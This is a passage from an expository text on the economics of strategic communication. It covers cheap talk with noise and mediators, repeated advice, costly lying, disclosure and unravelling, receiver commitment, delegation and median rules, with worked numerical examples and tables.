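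In this equilibrium, a sender in the lowest interval picks at random from almost all the messages, while each of the other intervals has one message of its own. A random error therefore nearly always looks like a report from the lowest interval. Five-sixths of the messages that indicate that interval are genuine, with an average state of 0.02, and one-sixth are errors, with an average state of 0.5. The receiver's best estimate is 5/6 × 0.02 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.1, far above the middle of the interval.

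The sender in state 0 wants 0.1. Noise makes a low report less damaging to the sender, so more low states can separate from the rest. With three intervals and no errors, the receiver's loss would be 0.0280. The errors, and the receiver's inability to recognise them, add 0.0020, which is less than the improvement from having three intervals.

### The best a mediator can do

The sender can report to a neutral mediator, who can deliberately add noise before recommending an estimate that the receiver is free to reject. A mediator who only passed on reports or made them vaguer would not help, because the sender could do that alone. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) work out how much a mediator can achieve in the uniform example.

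Let R be the residual variance and s the expected loss of a sender in state 0. As the state rises, the sender's expected loss changes at a rate of −2 times the gap between the average estimate in that state and θ + b. Changes in the sender's own report do not affect this rate, because the report is already the best one. Adding up the changes from state 0 and averaging over all states gives the sender an expected loss of s − 2R + b. This step uses the facts that the estimates average ½ and that the average of θa equals the average of a². The sender's expected loss is also R + b², so

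R = [b(1 − b) + s] / 3.

The formula applies to any talk, with or without noise or a mediator, as long as the sender chooses the best report and the receiver the best estimate. In the three-interval equilibrium with b = 0.05, s is 0.017², or about 0.0003, and the formula gives 0.0159. R is lowest, at b(1 − b)/3, when the sender in state 0 gets exactly the estimate b. The noisy equilibrium described above reaches this minimum, so no mediator could improve on it.

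| Bias b | Intervals in the best equilibrium | Receiver's loss | Loss with the best mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

A mediator helps most when the bias is around ¼, where direct talk stops conveying information. A mediator cannot help when the bias is ½ or more.

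Two rounds of direct conversation can sometimes replace the mediator. Goltsman and colleagues describe a scheme by Krishna and Morgan in which the sender first says whether the state is above some threshold, while the two sides exchange random messages that act as a coin toss neither can control. If the state is high, the toss determines whether the sender gives further detail. The sender dislikes this uncertainty, so they are willing to reveal more in the first round. Goltsman and colleagues prove that a finite conversation can match the best mediator only when b is at most ⅛.

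A mediator can do less for a sender who always wants a higher estimate. The vendor who earns a fee if the estimate is at least 50 could earn it with probability 0.66 by committing to a disclosure rule, but can never earn it through a mediator. The vendor would give the mediator whichever report offered the best chance of the fee, so that chance must be the same in every state. Earning the fee would then reveal nothing about the project, so the estimates that earned it would average 33, which is impossible because each must be at least 50. In *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, Corrao and Dai (2023) prove more generally that when the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, a mediator can match the value of commitment only if cheap talk can already do so.

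Mediation is harder still to analyse when the people who hold the information also act on it. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, study firms that set prices after reporting to a mediator. If each firm's private information is about its own costs, no mediator can make the reports informative. If it is about demand, a mediator can, provided the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average.

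### Talking again tomorrow

If a sender advises the same receiver many times, and the receiver eventually learns each state, the receiver can keep the sender completely honest by threatening to ignore them forever after one lie. But carrying out the threat would hurt both sides, and they could agree to forget the lie and start again.

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, therefore consider only agreements in which no future course of play is worse for both sides than another. They prove that under this restriction the receiver cannot get close to the full benefit of honesty. In the uniform example, the best agreements for patient players have the sender tell the truth and the receiver choose θ + λb in return. Here λ is positive but less than ½, so the receiver goes part of the way towards the sender's ideal.

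With b = 0.05, the receiver's loss under such an agreement is below 0.0006, compared with 0.0159 in a single conversation. A single conversation becomes useless once the bias is large enough, but under an agreement the receiver can keep the loss close to 0.017, about a fifth of the loss with no information, even as the bias grows without limit.

Repetition can also make a sender who always wants a higher estimate tell the truth. In Kivinen and Kuzmics's version, the receiver knowingly adds a fixed amount to every estimate, so the average estimate exceeds the prior mean. The amount is larger when the state is more spread out. The agreement depends on both sides being patient and on the receiver learning the truth after each round, which may be unrealistic for advice about distant events.

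### Which issues get discussed?

When a receiver estimates several quantities under squared-error loss, the weights on different errors do not affect the receiver's best estimate, but they can affect what the sender is willing to reveal. *Communicating about Endogenous Issues* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2026) studies a sender and a receiver who agree on the ideal decision but care about different errors. The receiver has limited attention and can act on only a few numbers.

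In the main example, a firm's owner must set budgets for two products but can take in only one figure from a manager who knows the ideal budgets. The ideal budgets are independent and equally variable. The manager's main goal is to get the total right, and a separate, lesser goal is to get the difference between the budgets right. The owner cares mainly about the first product.

The manager cannot credibly report the first product's ideal budget. If the owner used the report to set only that budget, the manager would inflate the figure whenever the second product needed more money, to bring total spending closer to the ideal total. The manager can credibly report the ideal total or the ideal difference, because errors in one do not affect how much the manager cares about errors in the other. The sender's priorities, not the receiver's, therefore determine which issues the two can discuss.

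A manager with the same priorities as the owner is not always better. Suppose the owner puts a weight of 98 on the first product and 2 on the second. Hearing about either the total or the difference is worth 50 to the owner. A like-minded manager could report on either product separately, which would be worth 98 for the first product and 2 for the second. An owner who fears that they would end up discussing the less important product may prefer the manager with different priorities.

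## What happens when lying is costly or claims can be checked?

A vendor who wants the highest possible estimate can't change it by cheap talk. If exaggeration carries a penalty that the receiver understands, the vendor's reports can reveal the project's value exactly, even though every report is false. A sceptical receiver can also learn the exact value if the vendor can withhold evidence but not fake it. The receiver learns less in the first case if they don't know how much the vendor stands to gain, and in the second if the vendor may have no evidence to show.

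### Everyone exaggerates and nobody is fooled

Let r be the value that the vendor reports, and let the vendor's payoff be

k·a − (c/2)(r − θ)².

The vendor earns k for each unit of the estimate a, so k measures the vendor's *stakes*. The second term is the cost of a false report, and c sets how quickly that cost grows. The cost could be the expected fine from an audit, the work of making false accounts consistent, or a dislike of lying.

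Assume that the receiver knows k and c, and that values and reports can be any number. Suppose the receiver subtracts a fixed amount s from every report. The vendor then maximises k(r − s) − (c/2)(r − θ)². Raising the report by one small unit gains k and adds c(r − θ) to the cost, and these balance when

r = θ + k/c.

The vendor therefore overstates by k/c whatever s is, and the receiver's best response is to subtract k/c. The estimate is exactly θ, and the vendor's payoff is kθ − k²/(2c). A vendor who could not lie would get the same estimate without losing the k²/(2c).

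With k = 1 and c = 0.05, the vendor overstates by 20 at a cost of 0.025 × 400 = 10. A vendor with a project worth 10 reports 30, and the receiver estimates 10. If this vendor alone reported truthfully, the receiver would take the report of 10 to mean −10. The vendor would save 10 in lying costs but lose 20 from the lower estimate. All vendors would be better off if they all reported truthfully and the receiver knew it, but each would then gain by overstating again.

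The vendor is worse off when lying costs less, so a vendor who expects to play this game should welcome heavier penalties for lying. Halving c to 0.025 doubles the overstatement to 40 and raises its cost to the vendor from 10 to 20.

Many quantities have a lowest possible value, such as zero. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, solve an example of this kind for a sender with a fixed bias, and the vendor's reports satisfy the same equation:

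r′(θ) × (r(θ) − θ) = k/c.

Here r′(θ) is the rate at which reports rise with the state, so raising the report by one unit raises the estimate by 1/r′(θ). A vendor with a worthless project tells the truth, because the receiver recognises the lowest state anyway and cannot estimate less than zero. The overstatement grows with the project's value and approaches k/c. If every value from zero upwards is possible and k/c is 20, vendors with projects worth 0, 10 and 100 report 0, about 24 and about 120.

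Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani prove that a fully revealing equilibrium exists for any positive cost of lying if the state has no upper limit. The department head could then convey the exact value, whereas cheap talk could convey only ranges when the possible values were close together.

### An audience that is partly naive

Naive receivers can restrain a sender in the same way as a cost of lying. Suppose a committee's average estimate sets the department head's budget, and a quarter of its members take reports at face value. The department head wants the average to exceed θ by 20, so he reports θ + 80. The naive members estimate θ + 80, the others work out θ, and the average is θ + 20. In general, the overstatement equals the bias (here 20) divided by the naive share, so if only a tenth of the members were naive, the overstatement would be 200.

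If there is only one receiver, who is naive with probability ¼, the department head sends the same report, but there are no other receivers' estimates to average with. The estimate is 60 above the department head's ideal if the receiver is naive and 20 below it otherwise, for an expected loss of 1,200. A vendor would not limit its exaggeration in either case, because no estimate is too high for it.

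Kartik and colleagues use this model to explain why financial analysts give overoptimistic recommendations that mislead some investors. If lying were costly, though, even fully informed receivers would hear inflated reports, so inflated language alone is not evidence that anyone has been misled. Whether clients are misled matters for policy, because a bank whose clients all discount its advice correctly has its own reasons to separate its analysts from its investment bankers, while a bank that gains from naive clients may separate them only if the law requires it.

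### A ceiling on reports

Full revelation may be impossible when reports have an upper limit. Suppose the state is uniform between 0 and 1 and reports must also lie between 0 and 1, like a score or a percentage. A vendor in state 0.95 might need to report more than 1 to be distinguished from vendors in lower states. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, proves that full revelation is then impossible no matter how costly lying is, if the truth is the least costly report and vendors in higher states send higher reports. In the equilibria that Kartik studies, vendors in low states inflate their reports but still reveal their state, while vendors in high states all send the highest allowed report.

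Let t be the cutoff. Vendors below t follow the equation for r(θ) given above, starting from r(0) = 0. Vendors above t all report 1, and the receiver estimates the middle of their interval, (1 + t)/2. A vendor exactly at t must be indifferent between joining them and sending the report r(t) that would reveal t:

k(1 + t)/2 − (c/2)(1 − t)² = kt − (c/2)(r(t) − t)².

Solving this for several values of k/c gives:

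| k/c | States revealed exactly | Estimate after a report of 1 | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.0004 |
| 0.2 | below 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.0028 |
| 0.5 | below 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.0282 |
| 1 or more | none | 0.50 | 0.0833 |

When k/c is 0.2, reports rise to about 0.88 at the cutoff and then jump to 1. A vendor in state 1 tells the truth and gets an estimate of only 0.84, because vendors in states as low as 0.68 send the same report. Once k/c reaches 1, even a vendor in state 0 would rather claim 1 than tell the truth, and reports carry no information.

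A sender with a fixed bias does not always want the highest estimate, so senders who all report the maximum may still use cheap talk to indicate which interval their true value lies in. For example, two people can both give the top grade but describe it differently. Suppose misreporting reduces this sender's payoff by λ times the square of the lie. Kartik finds that communication is then possible whenever the bias is below ¼ + λ, compared with ¼ for cheap talk alone.

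As the cost of lying approaches zero, every sender may report the maximum. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004), the receiver can then tell senders apart only by the cheap talk that accompanies their reports. An observer who sees only the identical reports could wrongly conclude that the receiver has learned nothing.

### When the receiver does not know the stakes

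The receiver could subtract k/c because they knew k. In 2000, Fischer and Verrecchia modelled a company manager whose stakes investors don't know. Nguyen (2015) sets out the solution in *Reporting Bias*. Some managers want a high share price and others a low one, so k can be positive or negative.

Let θ and k be independent standard normal variables, and let c = 1. Suppose the receiver's estimate is a = βr. The sender maximises kβr − ½(r − θ)² and so reports

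r = θ + βk.

To the receiver, βk is noise with variance β². With normal variables, the posterior mean is the report multiplied by the state's share of the report's variance, so

β = 1/(1 + β²).

The solution is β ≈ 0.68. If the receiver used a slope of 1, senders would exaggerate so much that the best slope would be 0.5. If the receiver then used 0.5, senders would exaggerate less and the best slope would rise to 0.8. Repeating these adjustments leads to 0.68.

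The remaining variance is 1 − β, or about 0.32. After a report of 2, for example, the receiver attributes 1.36 to the state and 0.64 to exaggeration, but cannot tell how far off this split is. If the receiver knew k, it would subtract the exaggeration and the remaining variance would be zero. The slope of 0.68 is the best response to senders' actual reports, but a receiver who could commit to a slope in advance would choose a smaller one to discourage exaggeration.

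Lower lying costs now reduce what the receiver learns. When c falls from 2 to 0.5, the slope falls from 0.85 to 0.5 and the remaining variance rises from 0.15 to 0.5. Doubling the standard deviation of the stakes has the same effect on the slope as halving c. Changing the average of k doesn't affect the slope, because the receiver can subtract the expected exaggeration.

Senders may also gain from being able to lie. With c = 1, exaggeration directly lowers the sender's payoff by 0.23 on average, but it raises the average value of k·a by 0.47 because senders with positive stakes get higher estimates and those with negative stakes get lower ones. The estimates still average to the prior mean of zero. If the stakes have mean μ and variance σ², the average net gain is β²(σ² − μ²)/(2c). This gain is negative when almost everyone wants to push the estimate in the same direction, because the receiver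 then corrects for most of the exaggeration.

In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study people who differ in both their natural behaviour and their ability to game a measure. When the stakes are higher, the measure carries more information about their ability to game it and less about their natural behaviour. Showing the measure to new observers can therefore harm the existing ones. In the normal example, if a second receiver starts to use the same report and the sender cares about both estimates equally, the sender's stakes double. The slope then falls from 0.68 to 0.5, and the first receiver's remaining variance rises from 0.32 to 0.5.

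*Stakes and Signals* finds a different result in a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the entrance exam, which is consistent with wealthier students preparing more. Yet the higher stakes made scores more informative about how students would do in college. The normal example assumes that k is unrelated to θ. If those who push their scores up also tend to do better later, the exaggeration helps to predict the outcome. A receiver therefore needs to know whether the incentive to exaggerate is related to the quantity they want to estimate.

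### Private reference points

The cost of misreporting may depend on how far the report is from something other than the truth. An analyst may have to justify a price target with an in-house valuation model, and an auditor may have to defend a rating against an internal score. In *Private Languages*, Bertomeu (2026) studies senders who know the state and also have a reference point p that the receiver cannot see. Their cost depends on r − p, where r is the report.

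In the version with normal variables, the state is standard normal. Let p = θ + x, where x is independent standard normal noise. The sender has a fixed bias b, and loses ½(a − θ − b)² from the estimate and (c/2)(r − p)² from misreporting. If β is the receiver's slope, a one-unit change in x moves the report c/(c + β) times as much as a one-unit change in θ. When c is small, the sender pays little attention to the reference point and the noise almost disappears from the report. For b = 0.5, Bertomeu's formulas give:

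| c | Remaining variance | Average overstatement | Sender's average misreporting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.276 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 49.5 | 12.3 |

Strict enforcement makes senders stick to their noisy reference points, so the receiver is less well informed. A small cost of lying brings the receiver close to full information, but with no cost the game is cheap talk again.

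This precision comes with a large loss for the sender. Bertomeu shows that if the state is bounded, the average misreporting cost approaches a finite limit as c falls. In the uniform example with a bias of 0.05 and the squared-error losses used for cheap talk, that limit is 0.05. The sender's total expected loss is then 0.0525, compared with 0.0184 in the three-interval cheap-talk equilibrium. The sender would therefore prefer no misreporting cost, although the receiver would prefer the small one.

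The result requires that the sender gain more from a higher estimate when the state is higher, as the department head does. A vendor with known stakes gains k per unit in every state and so reports p + βk/c. The overstatement is the same in every state, and the receiver learns only p. In the normal example, the remaining variance is then 0.5, however small c is. Bertomeu's proof also requires that reports have no upper limit, so it would be a mistake to apply the result to a bounded rating scale. The proof further assumes that, as costs vanish, the receiver's response approaches the one that would apply without noise.

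Senders often combine a number with a label, as when an analyst gives both a price target and a "buy" recommendation. Bertomeu assumes that labels are costless and that the sender picks one before seeing the reference point. When the bias is small, labels can be very precise. Under further conditions on losses and noise, both sides then do best with labels alone, second best with labels and numbers together, and worst with numbers alone. Adding numbers makes labels less precise because it changes the incentives at the cutoffs, so the labels must cover wider intervals. In one example with a larger bias, both sides do best with labels and numbers together.

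### Claims that can be withheld but not faked

Now suppose the vendor holds documents that prove the project's value and can hide them but not alter them. A receiver who ignored the vendor's motives would estimate the value at 33 after silence. A vendor whose project is worth 100 would then show the documents. The receiver should realise that a silent vendor's project is worth 0 or 10, and lower the estimate after silence to about 4.3. A vendor whose project is worth 10 would then rather prove it. Only vendors with worthless projects stay silent, so the receiver's estimate after silence falls to 0.

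Economists call this *unravelling*. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may label a box truthfully or leave it blank. Buyers who read "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached a similar conclusion about salesmen who withhold information.

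The averaging result gives a short proof. The vendor can always prove the value and get an estimate of θ, so in equilibrium no vendor gets less than θ. The average estimate equals the prior mean, which is the average of θ, so no vendor can get more than θ, except in cases with probability zero.

Grossman's argument implies that a law forcing sellers to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying if disclosure is free and an outsider can check the claims at no cost. These conditions hold for a diamond's weight but not for a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. Where buyers cannot check quality directly, a warranty can sometimes replace proof. Grossman shows that risk-averse buyers should treat anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality if breakdowns depend only on quality.

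Absolute error can stop the unravelling. Suppose the receiver already knows that the project has passed the technical trial. An absolute-error receiver then estimates 100, and there is an equilibrium in which every vendor stays silent, because no vendor can raise the estimate above 100 by disclosing more. A squared-error receiver would estimate only 62, so the vendors with the best projects would disclose and start the unravelling.

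Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, proves that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome if the sender can prove any true statement and always wants a higher action, and the receiver has diminishing marginal utility. Squared error meets the last condition because each extra unit of error matters more than the one before, whereas under absolute error each extra unit matters equally.

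Kartik connects this result to costly lying by letting the sender stay silent at no cost. If the sender always wants a higher estimate, there are equilibria in which the sender never stays silent, because the receiver would treat silence as an admission of the lowest state. These equilibria approach truthful disclosure as lying becomes very costly. As the cost of lying approaches zero, they approach an outcome in which the sender always claims the highest state and the receiver learns nothing.

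Unravelling also depends on receivers being sceptical about silence, and Hagenbach and Saucet show that people's ability to do this varies with the circumstances.

### When silence may be innocent

Dye's 1985 model allows for senders who have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. Suppose the state is uniform between 0 and 1, half of senders have no evidence, and having evidence is unrelated to the state. Let s be the receiver's estimate after silence. A sender with evidence discloses it if θ is above s and otherwise keeps quiet. The silent group therefore contains all the senders without evidence, whose average state is ½, and a fraction s of those with evidence, whose average state is s/2. The estimate must equal the group's average:

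s = (½ × ½ + ½ × s × s/2) / (½ + ½ × s).

This simplifies to s² + 2s − 1 = 0, so s = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Unravelling stops there, and senders with evidence of lower values hide it. The residual variance is 0.057, compared with 0.042 if everyone with evidence disclosed it.

Senders with bad evidence gain by pretending to have none. Senders who really have none lose, because the receiver estimates their state at 0.41 when it averages 0.5. They would benefit from proving that they have no evidence, if they could.

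If a share q of senders have no evidence, the same calculation gives s = √q/(1 + √q). With q = 0.1, s is 0.24, and with q = 0.01 it is still 0.09. So even if only one sender in a hundred has no evidence, senders with evidence of values in the bottom 9% can hide it.

In the project example, suppose half of vendors have no documents. Those who can prove a value of 100 do so, and the receiver's estimate after silence is 18/0.85, or about 21. A vendor who can prove a value of 10 now prefers to stay silent.

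Disclosure costs have a similar effect, as in a 1983 model by Verrecchia. Suppose every sender has evidence and wants a high estimate, but showing the evidence costs f, perhaps because competitors will see it too. If the state is uniform between 0 and 1, senders below a cutoff t stay silent and get an estimate of t/2. A sender at the cutoff is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so t − f = t/2 and t = 2f. With a cost of 0.1, values below 0.2 stay hidden, and the receiver can't tell them apart even though it understands the senders' strategy.

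Evidence may also prove only part of what the receiver needs to know. In an example of Wu's, a firm may hire an applicant for finance, hire them for accounting or reject them. Half of applicants are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants. A degree proves that an applicant is skilled but not in which field. All applicants value a finance job at 2 and an accounting job at 1. Neither a degree nor an unproven statement is enough on its own to get a job, but together they can be. In the best equilibrium, skilled applicants show the degree and say which job they want. Analysts always ask for finance, and accountants do so half the time. The firm hires half of those who ask for finance and everyone who asks for accounting, so either request is worth 1 on average to the applicant. Because the degree rules out unskilled applicants, the request is informative enough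 for the firm to act on.

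## Would the receiver gain by committing to another rule?

The posterior mean is the receiver's best estimate once a report has arrived, but it may not be the best rule to commit to in advance. Senders choose their reports according to how they expect the receiver to use them, so committing to a different rule changes the reports as well as the estimates. This can lower the receiver's expected squared error.

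### Making less use of a report

In the normal example with unknown stakes, a sender who expects the estimate βr reports θ + βk. The estimate is then βθ + β²k. Since θ and k are independent with variance 1, the receiver's expected loss is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

In equilibrium the slope β is about 0.68, and the loss is 0.318. A receiver who can fix the slope in advance chooses the one that minimises the loss. The derivative of the loss is zero when 2β³ = 1 − β, which gives a slope of about 0.59 and lowers the loss to 0.289.

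The loss is the sum of two parts. The first is β²/(1 + β²), the variance that would remain if the receiver made the best use of the reports. The second is the extra loss from using a slope that is not the best response to those reports.

| Slope | Remaining variance | Extra loss from the wrong slope | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.113 | 0.313 |
| 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
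| 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |

If the receiver ignores reports, senders have no reason to distort them, so the reports are perfectly accurate. If the receiver takes reports at face value, senders exaggerate, and the receiver's loss is just as large as when it ignores them.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, explain why the best slope is below the equilibrium one. At the equilibrium slope of 0.68, the extra loss is at its minimum of zero, so a small change in the slope hardly affects it. But the remaining variance falls steadily as the slope falls. Lowering the slope by 0.01 reduces the remaining variance by about 0.006 and adds only 0.0004 to the extra loss. The same argument holds whenever a steeper slope makes the reports noisier.

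Frankel and Kartik show that when the stakes are unrelated to the state, the best slope on the reports for the receiver to commit to is always between 79% and 100% of the equilibrium slope. The reduction is largest when the stakes vary most.

The receiver can gain much more from commitment if senders in low states benefit most from exaggerating. Suppose the stakes have a standard deviation of 0.26 and a correlation of −0.99 with the state. Senders in low states push their reports up, and those in high states push them down, so the reports bunch together. The receiver needs a slope above 1 to spread them out, but a steeper slope makes senders bunch them further. Frankel and Kartik's formulas give an equilibrium slope of about 3.5, with a loss of 0.69. Committing to a slope of 1.59 would reduce the loss to 0.012. This is an extreme case, but negative correlation is plausible for online sellers,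 since those who pay for fake reviews may also sell worse products.

The advice can reverse if the receiver also wants to know about the stakes. In the original example, suppose the target is a weighted average of θ and k. If the weight on k is above 0.38, the receiver should commit to a slope steeper than the equilibrium one, because stronger incentives make the reports more informative about k. Colleges that use entrance exams like Brazil's may be in this position.

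### Why the promise is tempting to break

If the receiver promises a slope of 0.59 and senders believe it, they exaggerate less than in equilibrium. The receiver's best response to their reports is then a slope of 0.74, and switching to it would lower the loss from 0.289 to 0.258.

This works only if the senders don't foresee it. If they expect a slope of 0.74, they exaggerate more, and the receiver's loss from using it is 0.37. Further rounds of adjustment lead back to 0.68. A receiver who re-estimates the relationship between reports and outcomes every year and updates the rule may therefore settle on the equilibrium slope without noticing that a flatter rule would have done better.

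Competition also makes the promise hard to keep. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank that deliberately underused credit data would be at a disadvantage to other banks. Borrowers would still manipulate their records to suit those banks, so it would lose accuracy without getting more honest data. A dominant search engine can keep the promise more easily because website owners adjust their pages to its rule in particular.

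### Hiding the details from the receiver

A receiver who can't commit to a rule may do better with less information. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2019) studies an intermediary, such as a credit-scoring company, that sees several measures of a person and passes a single score to the receiver. People can distort each measure, for example by spreading their spending over several cards to appear to use less of their available credit. The intermediary wants the receiver's estimate to be accurate and can commit to a scoring formula, but the receiver can respond to the score however they like.

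With only one measure and a linear formula, the intermediary can't help because the receiver can undo the formula. For example, if the intermediary shrinks the report by a fifth, the receiver scales it back up. With two measures, the receiver can't undo the formula because many pairs of values lead to the same score.

Suppose that two measures are equally accurate before any distortion, each equal to a quality with variance 1 plus an independent error with variance 1. People's ability to inflate the second measure varies twice as much as their ability to inflate the first. Ball's equations give:

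| Arrangement | Weight on first measure | Weight on second measure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver sees both measures | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.3770 |
| Receiver sees only the best score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.3765 |
| Receiver commits to a rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.3747 |

The best score underweights the second measure, which discourages people from inflating it, and overweights the first. A receiver who could see both measures would want to move the weights to about 0.335 and 0.289, which would bring back some of the distortion. Showing the receiver only the score prevents this, but in this example the improvement is less than a quarter of the gain from full commitment. Even that gain is small compared with the 0.044 that distortion adds to the loss when the receiver sees both measures.

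In Ball's model, people whose errors are independent in this way also do better on average when the receiver can commit, because they put less effort into distortion while the average estimate stays the same.

The gain can be larger when the receiver has only two choices. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) gives the example of a head office deciding whether to close a branch that is viable with probability ⅔. The branch manager knows whether the branch is viable and prefers to buy new equipment only if it is, but cares more about keeping the branch open. If head office can see whether the manager buys the equipment, the manager of a failing branch will copy the manager of a viable one. Head office then learns nothing and makes the right decision two-thirds of the time.

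Suppose that head office sees only a supervisor's summary. The supervisor always reports "fine" if the manager invests, and reports "fine" or "bad" with equal probability if not. A manager with a failing branch is then willing not to invest, because the branch still has an even chance of staying open. Head office closes the branch only after "bad", and makes the right decision five times in six. Whitmeyer proves that when the receiver has two choices and cares about the message only for its information, blurring the message optimally serves the receiver as well as full commitment. This result doesn't carry over to a receiver who can choose any number. In Ball's linear setting, for instance, adding random noise to the score never helps.

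### Letting the sender decide

A receiver can also commit to letting the sender choose the estimate. In the uniform example with a bias of 0.05, the sender always chooses θ + 0.05, so the receiver's loss is 0.05² = 0.0025, compared with 0.0159 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. The receiver accepts a small, predictable error in exchange for an estimate that reflects everything the sender knows.

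The receiver can do slightly better by setting a cap. With a cap of 0.95, senders in states below 0.9 still choose θ + 0.05, and all those in higher states choose 0.95. This is the average of the states between 0.9 and 1, so it is the best single estimate for that group. The loss falls to

0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.00008 ≈ 0.0023.

For any bias b below ½, the best cap is 1 − b and the loss is b² − 4b³/3. Holmström proved that in this uniform example the receiver cannot do better by offering the sender any other set of permitted estimates.

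| Bias b | Best cheap talk | Sender decides | Sender decides, with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

Delegation with the best cap also gives the receiver a smaller loss than the best mediator, under whom the loss is b(1 − b)/3. The difference is b(1 − 2b)²/3, which is positive for every bias b between 0 and ½. A mediator can recommend only what the receiver is willing to follow, whereas a receiver who delegates has given up the right to object. Goltsman and colleagues find the same contrast between mediators and arbitrators, whose decisions are binding. They show that both should hold back some of the information, but only mediators should add noise.

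If the sender chooses 0.65, the receiver can work out that the state is 0.60 and would like to change the estimate. A sender who expected this would choose differently, and the two would be back to cheap talk. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that keeping even a veto usually makes the receiver worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

### When delegation loses

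Without a cap, the receiver's expected loss is b² under delegation and the prior variance when deciding alone, so delegation is better only if the bias is smaller than the prior standard deviation, which is 0.289 in the uniform example. In that example, delegation also beats cheap talk whenever cheap talk conveys any information, because the loss with two or more intervals is above b². Dessein shows more generally that delegation beats communication as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the receiver's uncertainty.

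The project example is different because its possible values are far apart. If the receiver delegates fully to the department head, the loss is 20² = 400, much less than the 1,941 from deciding alone but much more than the loss of about 17 under cheap talk. The receiver can match the cheap-talk loss by permitting only two estimates, 4.3 and 100, and letting the department head choose between them.

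The receiver can copy any cheap-talk equilibrium by delegating and permitting exactly the estimates that the equilibrium produces. As Wolitzky notes, delegation makes more outcomes possible because the receiver's choice no longer has to be a best response. So delegation with a well-chosen set of permitted estimates never does worse than cheap talk, although unlimited delegation may. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) show in *Optimal delegation* that the best set is a single interval when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

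The receiver gains nothing by delegating to the vendor, because the vendor would choose the highest permitted estimate in every state. The receiver's best option is to permit only 33, which amounts to deciding alone.

### Combining several reports

With several reporters, the receiver can commit to a formula for combining their reports. Suppose five people have the values 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own value. If the formula is the average, honest reports give 38. If the others are honest, the last reporter can raise the average to 90 by saying 350, since (10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 350)/5 = 90. But the first reporter can then bring it down to 10 by saying −390, and the two can keep countering each other without end.

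If reports must lie between 0 and 100, people can't keep escalating, but they still exaggerate. In equilibrium, the people with values of 10, 20 and 30 report 0, and those with values of 40 and 90 report 100. The average is 40, which happens to be close to the honest average, but the individual reports reveal very little about anyone's value.

If the receiver commits to using the median report instead, honest reports give a result of 30, and nobody can gain by lying. The last reporter would like a higher result, but is already above the median, so saying 350 instead of 90 leaves it at 30. Saying something below 30 could only lower it. Similarly, the first two reporters would like a lower result but can't get one by lying, and the person in the middle already has the ideal result. All this holds even if the others lie, so reporters don't need to guess what anyone else will say.

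Groups can't gain either. To raise the median above 30, at least one of the people with values of 10, 20 or 30 would have to report a number above 30, and that person would be worse off.

In 1980, Hervé Moulin described all the rules with this property that use only the reported values and treat reporters alike. Each rule takes the median of the reports and some fixed numbers that the receiver chooses in advance. For example, the median of the five honest reports and the fixed numbers 20, 40, 60 and 80 is 40. Averaging the exaggerated reports also gives 40, but under the median rule everyone has a reason to tell the truth.

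The median rule leads people to report honestly the value they want, which may differ from the state. Suppose the state is 30, all five reporters know it, and their biases are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 60. They report 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90, so the median is exactly right, while the average of these honest reports is 8 too high. But if all five had a bias of 20, the median would be 50. Using the median effectively delegates the decision to the person in the middle, so it works well only if that person's bias is small.

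The median can also waste information. Suppose the five values are independent readings of the state, with normal errors of variance 1, and each person wants the result to match their own reading. If the readings are reported honestly, their average has an expected squared error of 0.20, compared with about 0.29 for their median. A squared-error receiver with no other information would therefore prefer to average the reports after receiving them. Reporters who expected this would exaggerate, so the receiver must commit to the median rule in advance, as with the flatter slope and delegation.

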